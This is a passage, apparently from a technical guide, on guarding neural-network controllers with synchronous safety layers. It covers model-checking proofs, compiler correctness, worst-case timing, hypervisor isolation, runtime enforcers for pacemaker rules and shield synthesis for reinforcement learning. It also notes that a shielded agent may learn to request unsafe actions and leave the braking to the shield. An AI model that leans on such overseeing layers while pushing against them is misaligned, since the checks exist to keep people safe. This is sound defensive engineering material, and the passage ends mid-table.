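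A network can also create such a loop. If it takes the current throttle command as an input, the command and the network's request depend on each other. Giving the network `pre throttle` instead removes the loop, but the network then receives the command from the previous tick. Kind 2 sometimes reports a loop that does not exist, because it treats every output of an imported node as depending on every input. Suppose a network computes a distance from a camera image, the layer derives a driving mode from the distance, and the network then uses the mode to compute its request. There is no loop, but the builder has to split the network into two imported nodes before Kind 2 will accept the program.

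Parallel composition multiplies the number of states, which is a problem for compilers as well as model checkers. *Efficient compilation and execution of synchronous programs via type-state programming* (Malik, 2025) explains that merging all parallel Esterel modules into one state machine produces very fast code, but the machine can grow so large that compilation never finishes. Compilers that generate a control-flow graph avoid this, but it is harder to check properties of their output.

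Proofs usually avoid this multiplication by replacing a component with its contract, a statement of what it assumes of its inputs and what it then guarantees of its outputs. The model checker uses the contract when it checks the rest of the system, and must also check separately that the component fulfils it. Champion and colleagues tried this on flight-control software for a medium-sized aircraft and verified every component in about 400 seconds on an ordinary 2014 processor. They then analysed the top level of the system in one piece, with contracts only for the non-linear arithmetic that their solvers could not handle. That analysis had not reached a result after two hours.

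### From the proof to the machine code

The engine runs machine code translated from Lustre, so the proof is useful only if the translation preserves the proven property. Small differences in meaning between languages can matter. In the language that Malik compiles, for example, a program reacts to the signals of the previous tick, so a brake layer ported to it unchanged would act one tick late and break the rule.

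Vélus, a research compiler for Lustre, has a mathematical proof, checked with the Coq proof checker, that the assembly code it generates computes the same streams as the source equations. It builds on CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of the same kind. Manufacturers more often use Scade's code generator, which is qualified for aviation software. This means its vendor has given the authorities enough documentation and test evidence for an aircraft maker to skip certain checks of the generated code. Qualification is weaker evidence than a proof, and it covers only the translation to C, so someone still has to check what the C compiler does.

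The model checker may also contain errors, so Champion and colleagues had it produce a certificate for each proof, consisting of an invariant and the value of k that proves it. A separate solver can check the certificate without repeating the search. In their tests, generating and checking certificates increased the running time by less than a factor of ten. A project funded by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration used these certificates to help qualify the tool under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

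The proof may not hold for the running program if the model and the processor represent integers differently. The proof's `int` type has no largest value, but a 32-bit counter that grows by one every 10-millisecond tick overflows after 248 days and typically turns negative. The brake layer is safe from this because `hold` never exceeds 3. For other programs, Kind 2 has machine-integer types that overflow as the processor's do.

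### How long the network takes

The proof also assumes that each reaction ends within its tick. To show this, the builder has to work out the code's worst-case execution time. A timing tool builds a graph of all the paths through the compiled program. It then finds the path with the longest total time, assuming that each instruction takes as long as it can and each loop repeats the maximum number of times. Measurements can't replace this analysis, because the slowest path may never occur in a test.

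The brake layer is easy to analyse because it has only a few comparisons and no loops. A simple network also suits this analysis because it performs the same number of multiplications for every input. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two outputs needs 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,480 multiplications. If each takes 10 cycles, including the addition and memory accesses, an 80 MHz processor needs 44,800 / 80,000,000 seconds, or 0.56 milliseconds.

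*Synchronous neural networks for cyber-physical systems* (Roop, Pearce and Monadjem, 2018) proposes writing networks in Esterel and running them on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. It gives proven bounds for only two tiny networks. A follow-up, *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020), replaces Esterel with a tool that translates a trained network into plain C with fixed loops, which the timing tool for Patmos can analyse. The table gives the bounds for one 50-megahertz core.

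| Network | Connections | Bound in Roop and colleagues (ms) | Bound in Pearce and colleagues (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Adder | 15 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Rabbit | 576 | none | 2.93 |
| Wolf | 840 | none | 4.03 |
| Model race car | 24,320 | not tested | 82.83 |

The race car's network steers using laser distance readings and must deliver a command every 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels up to 24 centimetres. It meets this deadline only with fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers. With floating-point arithmetic, the upper bound on its running time is 3,235 milliseconds. Switching to fixed-point changes the network's outputs slightly. This may affect how well the car drives, but it doesn't affect a free-input proof, which holds for any network output.

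The bound of 82.83 milliseconds corresponds to about 170 cycles per connection, 17 times the figure in the illustration above. At that rate, the network with 4,480 multiplications would take 9.5 milliseconds instead of 0.56. A builder should therefore take the number of cycles per multiplication from the timing tool, not the processor's data sheet.

Pearce and colleagues also ran each network a million times on a Raspberry Pi to compare their C code with TensorFlow Lite, a popular framework for small devices. For the race car, TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average (0.096 against 0.98 milliseconds), but its slowest run took longer (2.27 against 1.40 milliseconds). TensorFlow Lite's slowest run of the nine-connection XOR network took 15.1 milliseconds, more than 500 times the average. Such outliers come from the operating system and the framework and have little to do with network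 size.

### Networks inside the synchronous program

Researchers are still trying to write the network and the layer in one synchronous language. One obstacle is that parts of a modern network run only in some ticks. In a mixture-of-experts network, for example, a small gating network selects which of several "experts" processes an input. The Lustre expression `x when c` has a value only in ticks in which c is true, and the compiler records this condition as the expression's clock, the rule for when its value is present. The compiler rejects `x + (x when c)` because the two operands have different clocks. Adding them would require queuing values of the first operand whenever c is false, and the queue could grow without limit.

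Gaudelier, Cohen and Potop Butucaru (2026) found in *Relaxed activation analysis of dataflow networks* that this check is too strict for networks that train while they operate. In their example, two values are present in exactly the same ticks, the training ticks that select the first expert. One value's clock is defined by filtering ticks by expert and then by training, and the other's by filtering in the reverse order. Lustre's clock calculus, the rules it uses to compare clocks, treats the two orders as different and rejects the program. Programmers have had to fill the gaps with default values, which wastes computation. The paper's new calculus ignores the order, and the researchers proved it correct and built a prototype compiler.

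A program that passes this check cannot deadlock or accumulate values without limit. Its execution time still needs a separate analysis. Since the example updates its weights during operation, a proof about the network itself would be out of date after the first training tick, but a free-input proof remains valid.

### Why large models cannot be timed this way

At 170 cycles per weight and 50 megahertz, a network with a billion weights would need about 57 minutes for one pass. A language model needs a pass for every token, or word fragment, it writes. Large models therefore run on graphics processors, where no comparable analysis is available. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, explain that the designers of these processors and their software frameworks optimise the average running time and accept large variations between runs.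 If several networks share a processor, they also compete for caches, buses and memory. The frameworks usually need a full operating system such as Linux, and according to Pearce and colleagues this alone rules out static timing analysis.

Language models add a loop with no fixed limit, because the length of an answer depends on its content. A builder can cap the number of tokens, but bounding the total time also requires a bound on the time per token. If the model runs in a data centre, the delay over the internet connection has no upper bound.

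Even a small network can have unpredictable timing on such a system. Nesti and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum under Linux, using a network of only 640 connections and a control period of 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, or 40 seconds of operation at this rate, a complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest exchange left a margin of only 24 microseconds, so one should expect a longer run to miss a deadline eventually.

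### When the answer is late

A missed deadline is harmless if the layer can work without the network's answer. In the brake layer, the builder adds an input `fresh`, which is true if the answer arrived in time, and replaces `request` with `request and fresh`. The rule still holds because the proof covered every true or false value in that position.

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, describes a "temporal enforcer" that can run when the network doesn't finish in time. The operating system gives a task a time budget B = C + E, where C is the time for the task's own computation and E is the enforcer's worst-case execution time. If the task has not finished after C, the operating system interrupts it and runs the enforcer, which sends a simple safe command, such as telling a drone to hover. The task's code needs no proven time bound,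 because the interruption limits it to C.

The budget also protects other tasks on the same processor, since a task that overruns would otherwise delay every lower-priority task. A classical result guarantees that all tasks will meet their deadlines if those with shorter periods have priority and the tasks together use no more than 69 per cent of the processor's time. The race car's network would use 83 per cent of its core. It might still be able to share the core with other tasks, but the builder would need a more precise analysis to prove it.

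An interrupted task continues in its next period and may then deliver a command based on old sensor data. De Niza and colleagues let the designer decide what happens to this command. Discarding it is the cautious choice, but then a network that is slightly late in every period never controls anything, and the system is safe but useless until someone gives the network more time.

They tested the method on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for the learned component, and a second enforcer checked each command against the fence. That enforcer ran an SMT solver in flight, and they never obtained a guaranteed bound on the solver's running time. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. The safety check itself overran, which is a good reason to compile the layer into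 a fixed sequence of instructions and keep solvers for the proof.

### Isolating the network on shared hardware

The free-input proof assumes that the network can influence the engine only through `request`. If the network and the layer share a processor, a bug in the network's software could overwrite `hold`, and heavy memory use could slow the layer down. Running them on separate computers would prevent this but add weight, cost and power consumption.

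Nesti and colleagues put the network and the layer on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between several operating systems. For the pendulum, the network ran under Linux on three virtual processors and the layer under a real-time operating system on a fourth. The hypervisor partitioned the cache and reserved memory bandwidth for each side. The network had no access to the sensors or the motor. The layer read the sensors, sent the measurements to the network and collected its output. Every 2 milliseconds, the layer checked whether a new output had arrived and, if not, could switch to a simpler controller.

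The layer's longest measured times for reading the sensors, exchanging data with the network, checking stability and running the state machine add up to about 13 microseconds, or only 0.3 per cent of the control period. These times were measured and are not proven upper bounds.

Their second system, a rover that drove along a corridor, provides weaker evidence. Both the network's side and the layer's side ran Linux, so the researchers could not prove a time bound for the layer either. To simulate an attack, they doubled the network's speed commands from outside, and the layer reduced them whenever the rover came close to a wall. This tested the speed limits but not the isolation, because the simulated attacker never tried to get from the network's side to the layer's.

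A builder can combine these methods to use a model whose running time nobody can bound. The layer runs on its own protected processor with a tick of, say, 10 milliseconds, and the model answers whenever it can. The layer counts the ticks since the last answer arrived and stops using that answer after 20 ticks, or 200 milliseconds. If the model attaches the time of the sensor reading to each answer, the layer can count from that time instead, so the limit also covers the time the model spent computing. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second then travels at most 4 metres on any one reading.

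## Correcting inputs and outputs at every tick

The programmer of the brake layer had to work out by hand when to overrule the network. Software can instead generate a layer from the safety automaton. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, in *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers*, published a method for this in 2017 that also covers rules about inputs. Their enforcer checks the inputs before the program reads them, and the outputs before they take effect. It treats the program in between as a black box, which can just as well be a neural network. ("Dividing a neural network into modules" describes enforcers attached to lane-change modules.)

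### Why the enforcer cannot stop or wait

Schneider's monitors prevent a violation by stopping the program. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues) describes enforcers that delay events in a buffer or suppress them. Buffering suits messages, which are usually still useful a second later. But a pacemaker that stops no longer stimulates the heart, and a delayed pulse comes at the wrong point in the heartbeat. A synchronous program has to emit all its outputs in every tick, so its enforcer can only replace the current values within the same tick.

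Some violations start with the inputs. Suppose a driver brakes while the cruise control is requesting speed, and the rule gives the brake priority. The enforcer then removes the cruise input and passes only the brake input to the controller. It can also remove inputs that an attacker has injected.

### The five requirements

In each tick the enforcer handles an event (x, y), where x contains the true-or-false values of all inputs and y those of all outputs. Let φ be the rule, σ the sequence of events so far and E(σ) the sequence the enforcer releases in its place. Let q be the state of the safety automaton after E(σ). Two edit functions list the values still permitted in q:

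- editO(q, x) contains every output y for which the event (x, y) does not lead to the violation state.
- editI(q) contains every input x for which editO(q, x) is not empty, so that at least one output remains possible.

The enforcer must meet five requirements for every σ and every new event (x, y). The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ≼ means "is a beginning of", and the dot appends an event.

- *Soundness*: E(σ) ⊨ φ. The released sequence always satisfies the rule.
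- *Monotonicity*: σ ≼ σ′ ⇒ E(σ) ≼ E(σ′). The enforcer cannot take back anything it has released.
- *Instantaneity*: |E(σ)| = |σ|. One event leaves for each event that arrives, so the enforcer cannot delay, drop or insert events.
- *Transparency*: E(σ)·(x, y) ⊨ φ ⇒ E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x, y). If the new event is acceptable after everything released so far, it passes unchanged.
- *Causality*: E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x′, y′) for some x′ in editI(q) and some y′ in editO(q, x′). The enforcer settles the input before the program computes its output, and the output afterwards.

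Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues extend the method to pacemakers in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) and point out that the causality requirement implies soundness and instantaneity.

Transparency is stricter here than in most earlier work, which requires the enforcer to leave a sequence unchanged only if the sequence never breaks the rule. Under that weaker definition, an enforcer could keep editing harmless events indefinitely after the first error. The stricter definition requires it to pass the next harmless event unchanged, so the network regains control as soon as its proposals are acceptable again.

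### One tick, step by step

With the automaton in state q, the enforcer does the following in each tick:

1. It reads the input x. If x is in editI(q), it forwards x. Otherwise it forwards some x′ from editI(q).
2. It calls the program exactly once, with the forwarded input, and reads the output y.
3. If the edit function editO permits y in state q with the forwarded input, it keeps y. Otherwise it picks a permitted output.
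4. It releases the resulting event and moves the automaton to the state this event leads to.

Step 1 changes an input only if every possible output would break the rule. An enforcer for the cart would never edit *obstacle*, because switching the motor off is always permitted.

Pinisetty and colleagues illustrate the method with inputs A and B, an output R, and the rule that B never occurs together with A or R. The automaton has only an initial state and a violation state, so the permitted values are the same in every tick. The table shows one possible run.

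| Tick | Inputs that arrive | Inputs forwarded | Program's output | Output released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | R | R |
| 2 | A and B | A | R | R |
| 3 | B | B | R | nothing |
| 4 | B | B | nothing | nothing |

In tick 2, no output could make A and B together acceptable, so the enforcer has to forward A alone, B alone or neither. It forwards A, and the program's R is then allowed. If it had forwarded B instead and the program had still emitted R, the enforcer would have had to remove R as well. In tick 3, the input is acceptable but the output is not. In tick 4, the enforcer does nothing.

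Two separate enforcers, one for inputs and one for outputs, cannot do this job. The output enforcer has no information about B, so to be safe it would have to remove R even in ticks without B, which breaks transparency. A layer that reads the inputs but edits only outputs, like the brake layer, can stop B and R from occurring in the same tick, but it cannot correct a tick in which A and B arrive together.

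### Which rules an enforcer can keep

An enforcer exists exactly if every reachable state other than the violation state has at least one event that does not lead to violation. In symbols, with q_v as the violation state:

∀q ≠ q_v ∃(x, y): (x, y) leads from q to some q′ ≠ q_v

A simple rule that fails this test allows any event in the first tick and no event in the second. It is a safety property because a violation shows after two ticks. But any event the enforcer releases in the second tick violates the rule, and releasing nothing violates instantaneity.

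In other rules, only some events lead to such a dead end. Transparency requires the enforcer to pass these events on because they do not break the rule yet. Software can repair the rule by repeatedly merging dead-end states with the violation state until no dead ends are left. The repaired rule is stricter, but it excludes only runs that would have failed anyway. If every event from the initial state then leads to violation, no enforcer for the rule exists.

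This condition is too permissive if the inputs are facts about the world, because it lets the enforcer choose the input as well as the output. For example, the brake rule conflicts with the rule about collisions from behind when a brake request and a warning arrive in the same tick. The repair removes this conflict by forbidding the two inputs from occurring together, so the enforcer will delete either the brake request or the warning. The released sequence then satisfies both rules even though the vehicle behind is still approaching.

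Soundness applies to the inputs as edited, not as they arrived. A builder should therefore let the enforcer edit commands, such as a cruise request, but treat measurements as read-only. The algorithm never edits inputs for rules that mention only outputs. Other rules require a stricter condition, that every state has a safe output for every input that may arrive. Software finds the states that meet this condition by solving a game against the environment ("Computing a shield that looks ahead").

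The inputs to many networks are hard to edit. Removing a cruise request only requires setting one signal to false, but a network that reads camera images has no single signal for a pedestrian.

### Timed rules for a pacemaker

The pacemaker in the second 2017 paper has two inputs, AS and VS, which report natural contractions of the heart's upper chambers (atria) and lower chambers (ventricles). Its outputs, AP and VP, are electrical pulses to the same chambers. An atrial event is AS or AP, and a ventricular event is VS or VP. The enforcer covers only a few life-or-death rules and leaves the rest of the therapy to the pacemaker:

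- P1: AP and VP never occur in the same tick.
- P2: a ventricular event follows each atrial event within a set time.
- P3: an atrial event follows each ventricular event within a set time.
- P4: two ventricular events are at least a minimum time apart.
- P5: the next ventricular event comes within a maximum time.

Pinisetty and colleagues write these rules as automata with integer clocks that count ticks. A clock replaces the long chain of states that a deadline otherwise needs, although the number of combinations to analyse still grows with the product of the clocks' maximum values. P2 is neither satisfied nor broken between an atrial event and the ventricular event that must follow. The paper therefore weakens soundness to require only that some continuation of the released sequence satisfies the rule.

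If neither VS nor VP has occurred by the last permitted tick, the enforcer for P2 adds VP. P4 is harder to enforce because no output can repair the violation when the heart beats too early. The algorithm instead deletes VS before the pacemaker reads it, so P4 holds for the signals the pacemaker receives, even though the heart did beat too early.

Converting a time limit from milliseconds to ticks causes an error of less than one tick. With 1-millisecond ticks, this is well within the specification's tolerance of ±5 milliseconds. A builder should round deadlines such as P2 down and minimum gaps such as P4 up. The evidence that every reaction fits within a 1-millisecond tick is weaker. The longest reaction without an enforcer took 583 microseconds, and adding enforcers hardly changed this, but the figure comes from random simulations and is not a proven worst-case execution time.

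### Choosing among permitted edits

The five requirements determine when the enforcer edits, but usually not which permitted value it picks. The basic algorithm picks one at random. To make the enforcer deterministic, Pinisetty and colleagues suggest a precomputed table with one replacement input for each state and one replacement output for each combination of state and input. They fill this table at random too. For a real device, an engineer should choose each entry, because some permitted values would work poorly in the physical system.

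For example, suppose the pacemaker has emitted nothing by the deadline of P2. An enforcer for P2 alone may emit either VP or both AP and VP, and emitting both stimulates both chambers at once. The pacemaker paper offers an alternative that picks the permitted value that changes the fewest signals, which here is VP alone.

Counting changed signals can't settle every case. When A and B arrive together, removing either one changes a single signal, so the builder has to set a priority, as in the rule for brake and cruise control. The count is also misleading when several signals encode a number. If three signals encode steering positions 0 to 7 in binary and the rule forbids position 3 (011), then positions 2 (010) and 7 (111) count as equally close, since each differs from 3 in one signal.

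In *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, Taleb, Hallé and Khoury found no published method for choosing the best of several valid replacements. They propose enforcers that compare the alternatives and select the best one by a criterion the builder has to define.

Editing an output can also leave the program's internal state out of step with the output that was released. If the enforcer adds a pulse, the pacemaker's timers continue as if there had been none, and the pacemaker may soon request another. The builder can feed the released output back as an input in the next tick, as with `pre throttle` in the brake layer. A network would need to be trained with this extra input to use it.

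### What enforcement costs

Pinisetty and colleagues built a generator for SCCharts, a synchronous language in which programs are state diagrams. They ran each test program five times for 1,000 ticks on a 1-gigahertz ARM processor, with and without an enforcer. The table gives mean times per tick for some of the programs.

| Program | Rules | Without enforcer (µs) | With enforcer (µs) | Increase (%) |
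|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, a small example | 1 | 0.998 | 1.368 | 37.1 |
| Faulty heart model | 2 | 1.346 | 1.869 | 38.9 |
| Traffic light | 3 | 4.039 | 4.707 | 16.5 |
| Pacemaker | 2 | 7.302 | 8.318 | 13.9 |
| Pacemaker with faulty heart | 2 | 9.195 | 10.306 | 12.1 |

They attribute the falling percentages to the constant time it takes to call the program. Their figures don't quite fit this, because the added time for programs with two rules ranges from 0.52 to 1.11 microseconds and is highest for the largest program. Even so, 1.11 microseconds is only about 0.01 per cent of a 10-millisecond tick.

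The pacemaker study ran 100,000 ticks of 1 millisecond on an 800-megahertz processor, ten times for each combination of rules and heart model. With a detailed heart model, enforcing one rule increased the running time by 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. With a much simpler model, the increase was 6.6 to 10.1 per cent, mainly because the model itself took less time to run. With the detailed model, enforcing P2 alone added 55 milliseconds to the whole run and enforcing P3 alone added 64, but enforcing both added 242, about twice the sum of the two.

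Both studies measured only time. Neither reports how often the enforcer intervened or how its edits affected the simulated heart. The evidence that the enforcers keep the rules is therefore the mathematical proof, and there is no evidence about patients.

### Enforcing several rules at once

For P2 and P3, Pinisetty and colleagues combined the two automata into one product automaton and generated a single enforcer from it. The generated code grew from 32 lines for each rule to 96 for both. The builder also has to search the product for dead ends and regenerate the enforcer whenever a rule changes. Rules change, for example, in *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Panda, Baird and colleagues, 2023), which uses enforcers to patch such systems step by step as new attacks appear.

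Enforcers for separate rules can interfere with each other's edits when connected in series, although that design is simpler. Suppose that on the last tick P2 allows, the heart has not beaten and the pacemaker emits only AP. If the enforcer for P1 comes first, it passes AP on, and the enforcer for P2 then adds VP, which breaks P1. In the opposite order, the enforcer for P2 adds VP first, and the enforcer for P1 has to remove one of the two pulses. If it removes VP, P2 fails. An enforcer built from the product avoids this conflict because its only permitted output is VP alone.

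Results are more encouraging for enforcers that can delay events. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) proves that connecting such enforcers in series works if the first rule is a safety property, but not for all rules that finite automata can express. Connecting them in parallel works for all of these rules, because each event is held until both enforcers allow it. Neither result carries over to synchronous enforcers. The parallel arrangement depends on waiting, which they cannot do, and the series arrangement fails in the pacemaker example even though P1 is a safety property.

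Time limits make series connections less reliable, even for enforcers that are not synchronous. *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (2023) found that these connections do not work in general for timed safety rules, and gave conditions on the form of the automata under which they do. A builder can check such conditions before connecting the enforcers.

The order of edits also matters for software agents. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) studies several gates, each with its own memory, that judge the same action of an AI agent. It shows that the result of two particular repair operations depends on which is applied first. It does not claim that all repairs behave this way, and it offers no general solution.

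A synchronous builder can avoid the ordering problem without generating code for the whole product. Each automaton reports the set of outputs it permits in the current tick, and a single selector picks a value that is in every set. In the pacemaker example, P1 permits anything except both pulses together, P2 permits any output that contains VP, and VP alone is the only value in both sets. The builder must still search for dead ends, because the sets may have no value in common in some states.

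## Computing a shield that looks ahead

Searching the safety automaton for dead ends covers only the rule, so it misses violations that follow from physics, such as when the warehouse cart detected an obstacle too late to stop and hit it. A shield also prevents these violations, as far as the environment model can predict them. Software computes the shield by solving a safety game between the system and the environment.

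### Solving the safety game

Each state of the game combines a state of the safety automaton with a state of the environment model. In each tick, the system picks an action a in the current state s. The environment then picks the next state from the set T(s, a), which contains every successor the model permits. The system wins if the automaton never enters its violation state.

The algorithm starts with the set W₀ of all states without a violation and removes states in rounds:

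Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for at least one action a}

The algorithm removes a state if, for every action the system can take there, the environment can move to a state already removed. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W is the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action a in state s exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ W. Every state in W has at least one such action, since the algorithm would otherwise have removed it. If the initial state is not in W, no shield exists, and the builder has to change the rule, the model or the starting conditions.

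Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) state in *Shield Synthesis* that standard algorithms run in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. In their version, the environment moves first in each tick, which suits a synchronous layer that reads its inputs before emitting outputs.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at v cells per tick towards a stationary obstacle g cells ahead. Its top speed is 4, and in each tick it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves at the new speed. The gap must stay at least 1. The table shows the largest gap that the algorithm has removed for each speed.

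| Speed v | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

At speed 4, for example, the car can slow only to 3 in the next tick, so round 1 removes every gap up to 3. A fourth round removes nothing. The last column equals v(v − 1)/2, the distance (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 that the car covers while braking. The winning region is therefore g > v(v − 1)/2.

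At gap 10 and speed 3, accelerating leaves a gap of 6 at speed 4. This satisfies the rule for now, but even full braking then shrinks the gap to 3, 1 and 0, so the shield blocks the acceleration. It permits constant speed, which leaves a gap of 7, because any gap above 3 is enough at speed 3.

For this car, the whole shield is a single comparison that permits a new speed u if g > u(u + 1)/2. With the shield in place, the winning region g > v(v − 1)/2 is an invariant that passes k-induction with k = 1, so a model checker can confirm the shield without relying on the software that solved the game.

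So far the environment has had no choices. Suppose a wet road can carry a moving car up to one extra cell per tick. Braking then takes up to v − 1 extra cells, and the winning region shrinks to g > (v − 1)(v + 2)/2. At gap 9 and speed 3, the car could keep its speed on a dry road. On the wet road the gap may fall to 5, and at speed 3 it has to exceed 5, so the shield makes the car brake. It would do so even if the car slid the extra cell only once in a thousand ticks, because the game doesn't include probabilities.

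### When the model is vague or wrong

The limits are harder to work out by hand if the rule has memory. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Solving the game, which has 602 states, gives a shield that forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

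They also proved that such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. A vague model fits more environments than a precise one, so it makes the shield more cautious.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Once the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts every later state as a win for the system, because the system only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield permits every action. A burst pipe that delivers 5 litres per second could switch off the protection without warning. A builder should make this state trigger an alarm and a default action.

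### Shields that deviate for at most k ticks

Bloem and colleagues design a shield to replace a forbidden output with one that lets the original outputs soon pass unchanged again. In their example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green can switch from one road to the other only after a tick in which both are red.

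Suppose the farm road has a green light and a faulty controller switches green directly to the highway. The shield can either keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it keeps the farm road green, it must override the controller again in the next tick, when the controller requests green for the highway a second time. If it turns both lights red, that second request is legal and passes unchanged.

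A k-stabilizing shield deviates from the controller's output for at most k consecutive ticks, including the tick of the violation, if the controller makes no other mistake in that time. The software computes one by adding a countdown from k to the game and treating any deviation outside the countdown as a loss for the system. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until the system can win. After a mistake, the shield cannot determine which legal output the controller should have produced, so it tracks all possibilities until later outputs rule some out. A second mistake during the countdown puts the shield into a permanent fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rule but no longer minimises its deviations.

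For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a machine must choose one of two modes in the first tick and keep it forever, but its first output mixes the two. The shield has to guess a mode, and if the machine continues in the other, the shield must override every later output.

The time needed to track all the possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rule's automaton. Bloem and colleagues tested rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. Their tool took 0.1 seconds for an automaton with 12 states and 242 seconds for one with 18. It exceeded the one-hour limit for three other sets of rules, one of which also had 12 states but more signals. Longer deadlines can also increase the computing time. For one rule, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 ticks increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the size of the shield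 from 2,901 to 13,140 logic gates. For a simpler rule, computing a shield with a deadline of 256 ticks took only 33 seconds.

### Shields during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has to try actions before it knows their effects, so it can break a safety rule many times during training. Alshiekh and colleagues used shields to prevent this, either by removing unsafe actions from the agent's choices or by replacing an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the second approach, the agent can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

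| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls; stay on a bomb for at most two steps | 2 s | No violations, and faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations; the best path only with a ranking of three actions and no penalties |
| Car driving around a block | Avoid walls | 2 s | No crashes, and faster learning; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
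| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out; otherwise surface only with rescued divers | Not reported | No violations, and unchanged performance |
| Water tank | No overflow, no dry tank, three seconds per valve setting | Under 1 s | The best policy sooner |

These experiments were small simulations in which the shield had unusually reliable information. The models of both grids were exact, and in Seaquest the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen image. The results therefore provide little evidence about shields that depend on error-prone sensors.

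Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that any learning algorithm proven to converge without a shield will converge with one, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same mathematical type. This generally requires that the agent can observe the shield's state and that the shield's method of picking replacement actions stays fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) claims that shields which reject actions have no convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent is a deep neural network. The two claims may be compatible, since many convergence proofs do not cover deep networks even without a shield.

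Training with a shield can make the agent depend on it. When the shield replaces an action, the training program must assign a reward to the rejected one. If it assigns the reward that the replacement earned, training does not discourage unsafe requests. At gap 10 and speed 3, for example, the grid car keeps its speed whether the agent requests constant speed or acceleration, so both requests earn the same reward. The agent may learn to request acceleration everywhere and leave the braking to the shield.

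If the training program instead punishes rejected requests, the agent learns to avoid them but is not guaranteed to avoid all of them. Punishment can also make the agent worse at its task, as in the larger grid. If the agent chooses from a restricted list, it never tries the forbidden actions and so learns nothing about their consequences.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a corrective shield has to stay on after training, whichever reward the program assigns. They didn't test the trained agents without their shields, so the experiments don't show how much the agents depend on them. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that makes the safety rule part of the reward. The trained agent then breaks the rule less often, but this method alone doesn't prevent violations during training.

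### Shields that accept some risk

Sometimes every available action carries a small risk, so no shield can guarantee that the system will keep the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore models the environment as a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each state that an action could lead to. Könighofer and colleagues explain that software computes the probability that the system will keep the rule after each action, and the shield blocks the action if this probability is below a threshold.

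Risk accumulates over time even when the shield limits the risk of each action. If the shield allows a 1 per cent risk in every tick, the probability of a violation within 100 ticks can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Suppose a coin toss sends a vehicle down the left or the right road, each road has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the total risk of a crash may be at most 50 per cent. An agent that takes only one of the shortcuts stays within this limit, but an agent that takes whichever shortcut it reaches always crashes. On the left road, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done on the right one. If it blocks the left shortcut, it interferes with an agent that takes only that shortcut. If it allows the left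 shortcut, it has to block the right one, which interferes with an agent that takes only the right shortcut. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.

A builder therefore has to decide which acceptable behaviour the shield will allow. Heck and colleagues start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and add choices from recorded or ongoing runs, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The order in which choices are added matters because a useless one added early can use up the risk that a useful one needs. Their online version blocks a new choice when it first occurs and can allow it only from the next run. They proved that updating the shield during a run can break the guarantee.

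The four simulated tasks used to test these shields have 15 to about 87,000 states. The table shows the results at a risk limit of 20 per cent for an agent that ignores safety. In each shield's column, the first number is the probability of a violation and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, both in per cent. The classical shield permits no avoidable risk, and the threshold shield limits only the risk that each action adds.

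| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical | Threshold | Online | Offline, from recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
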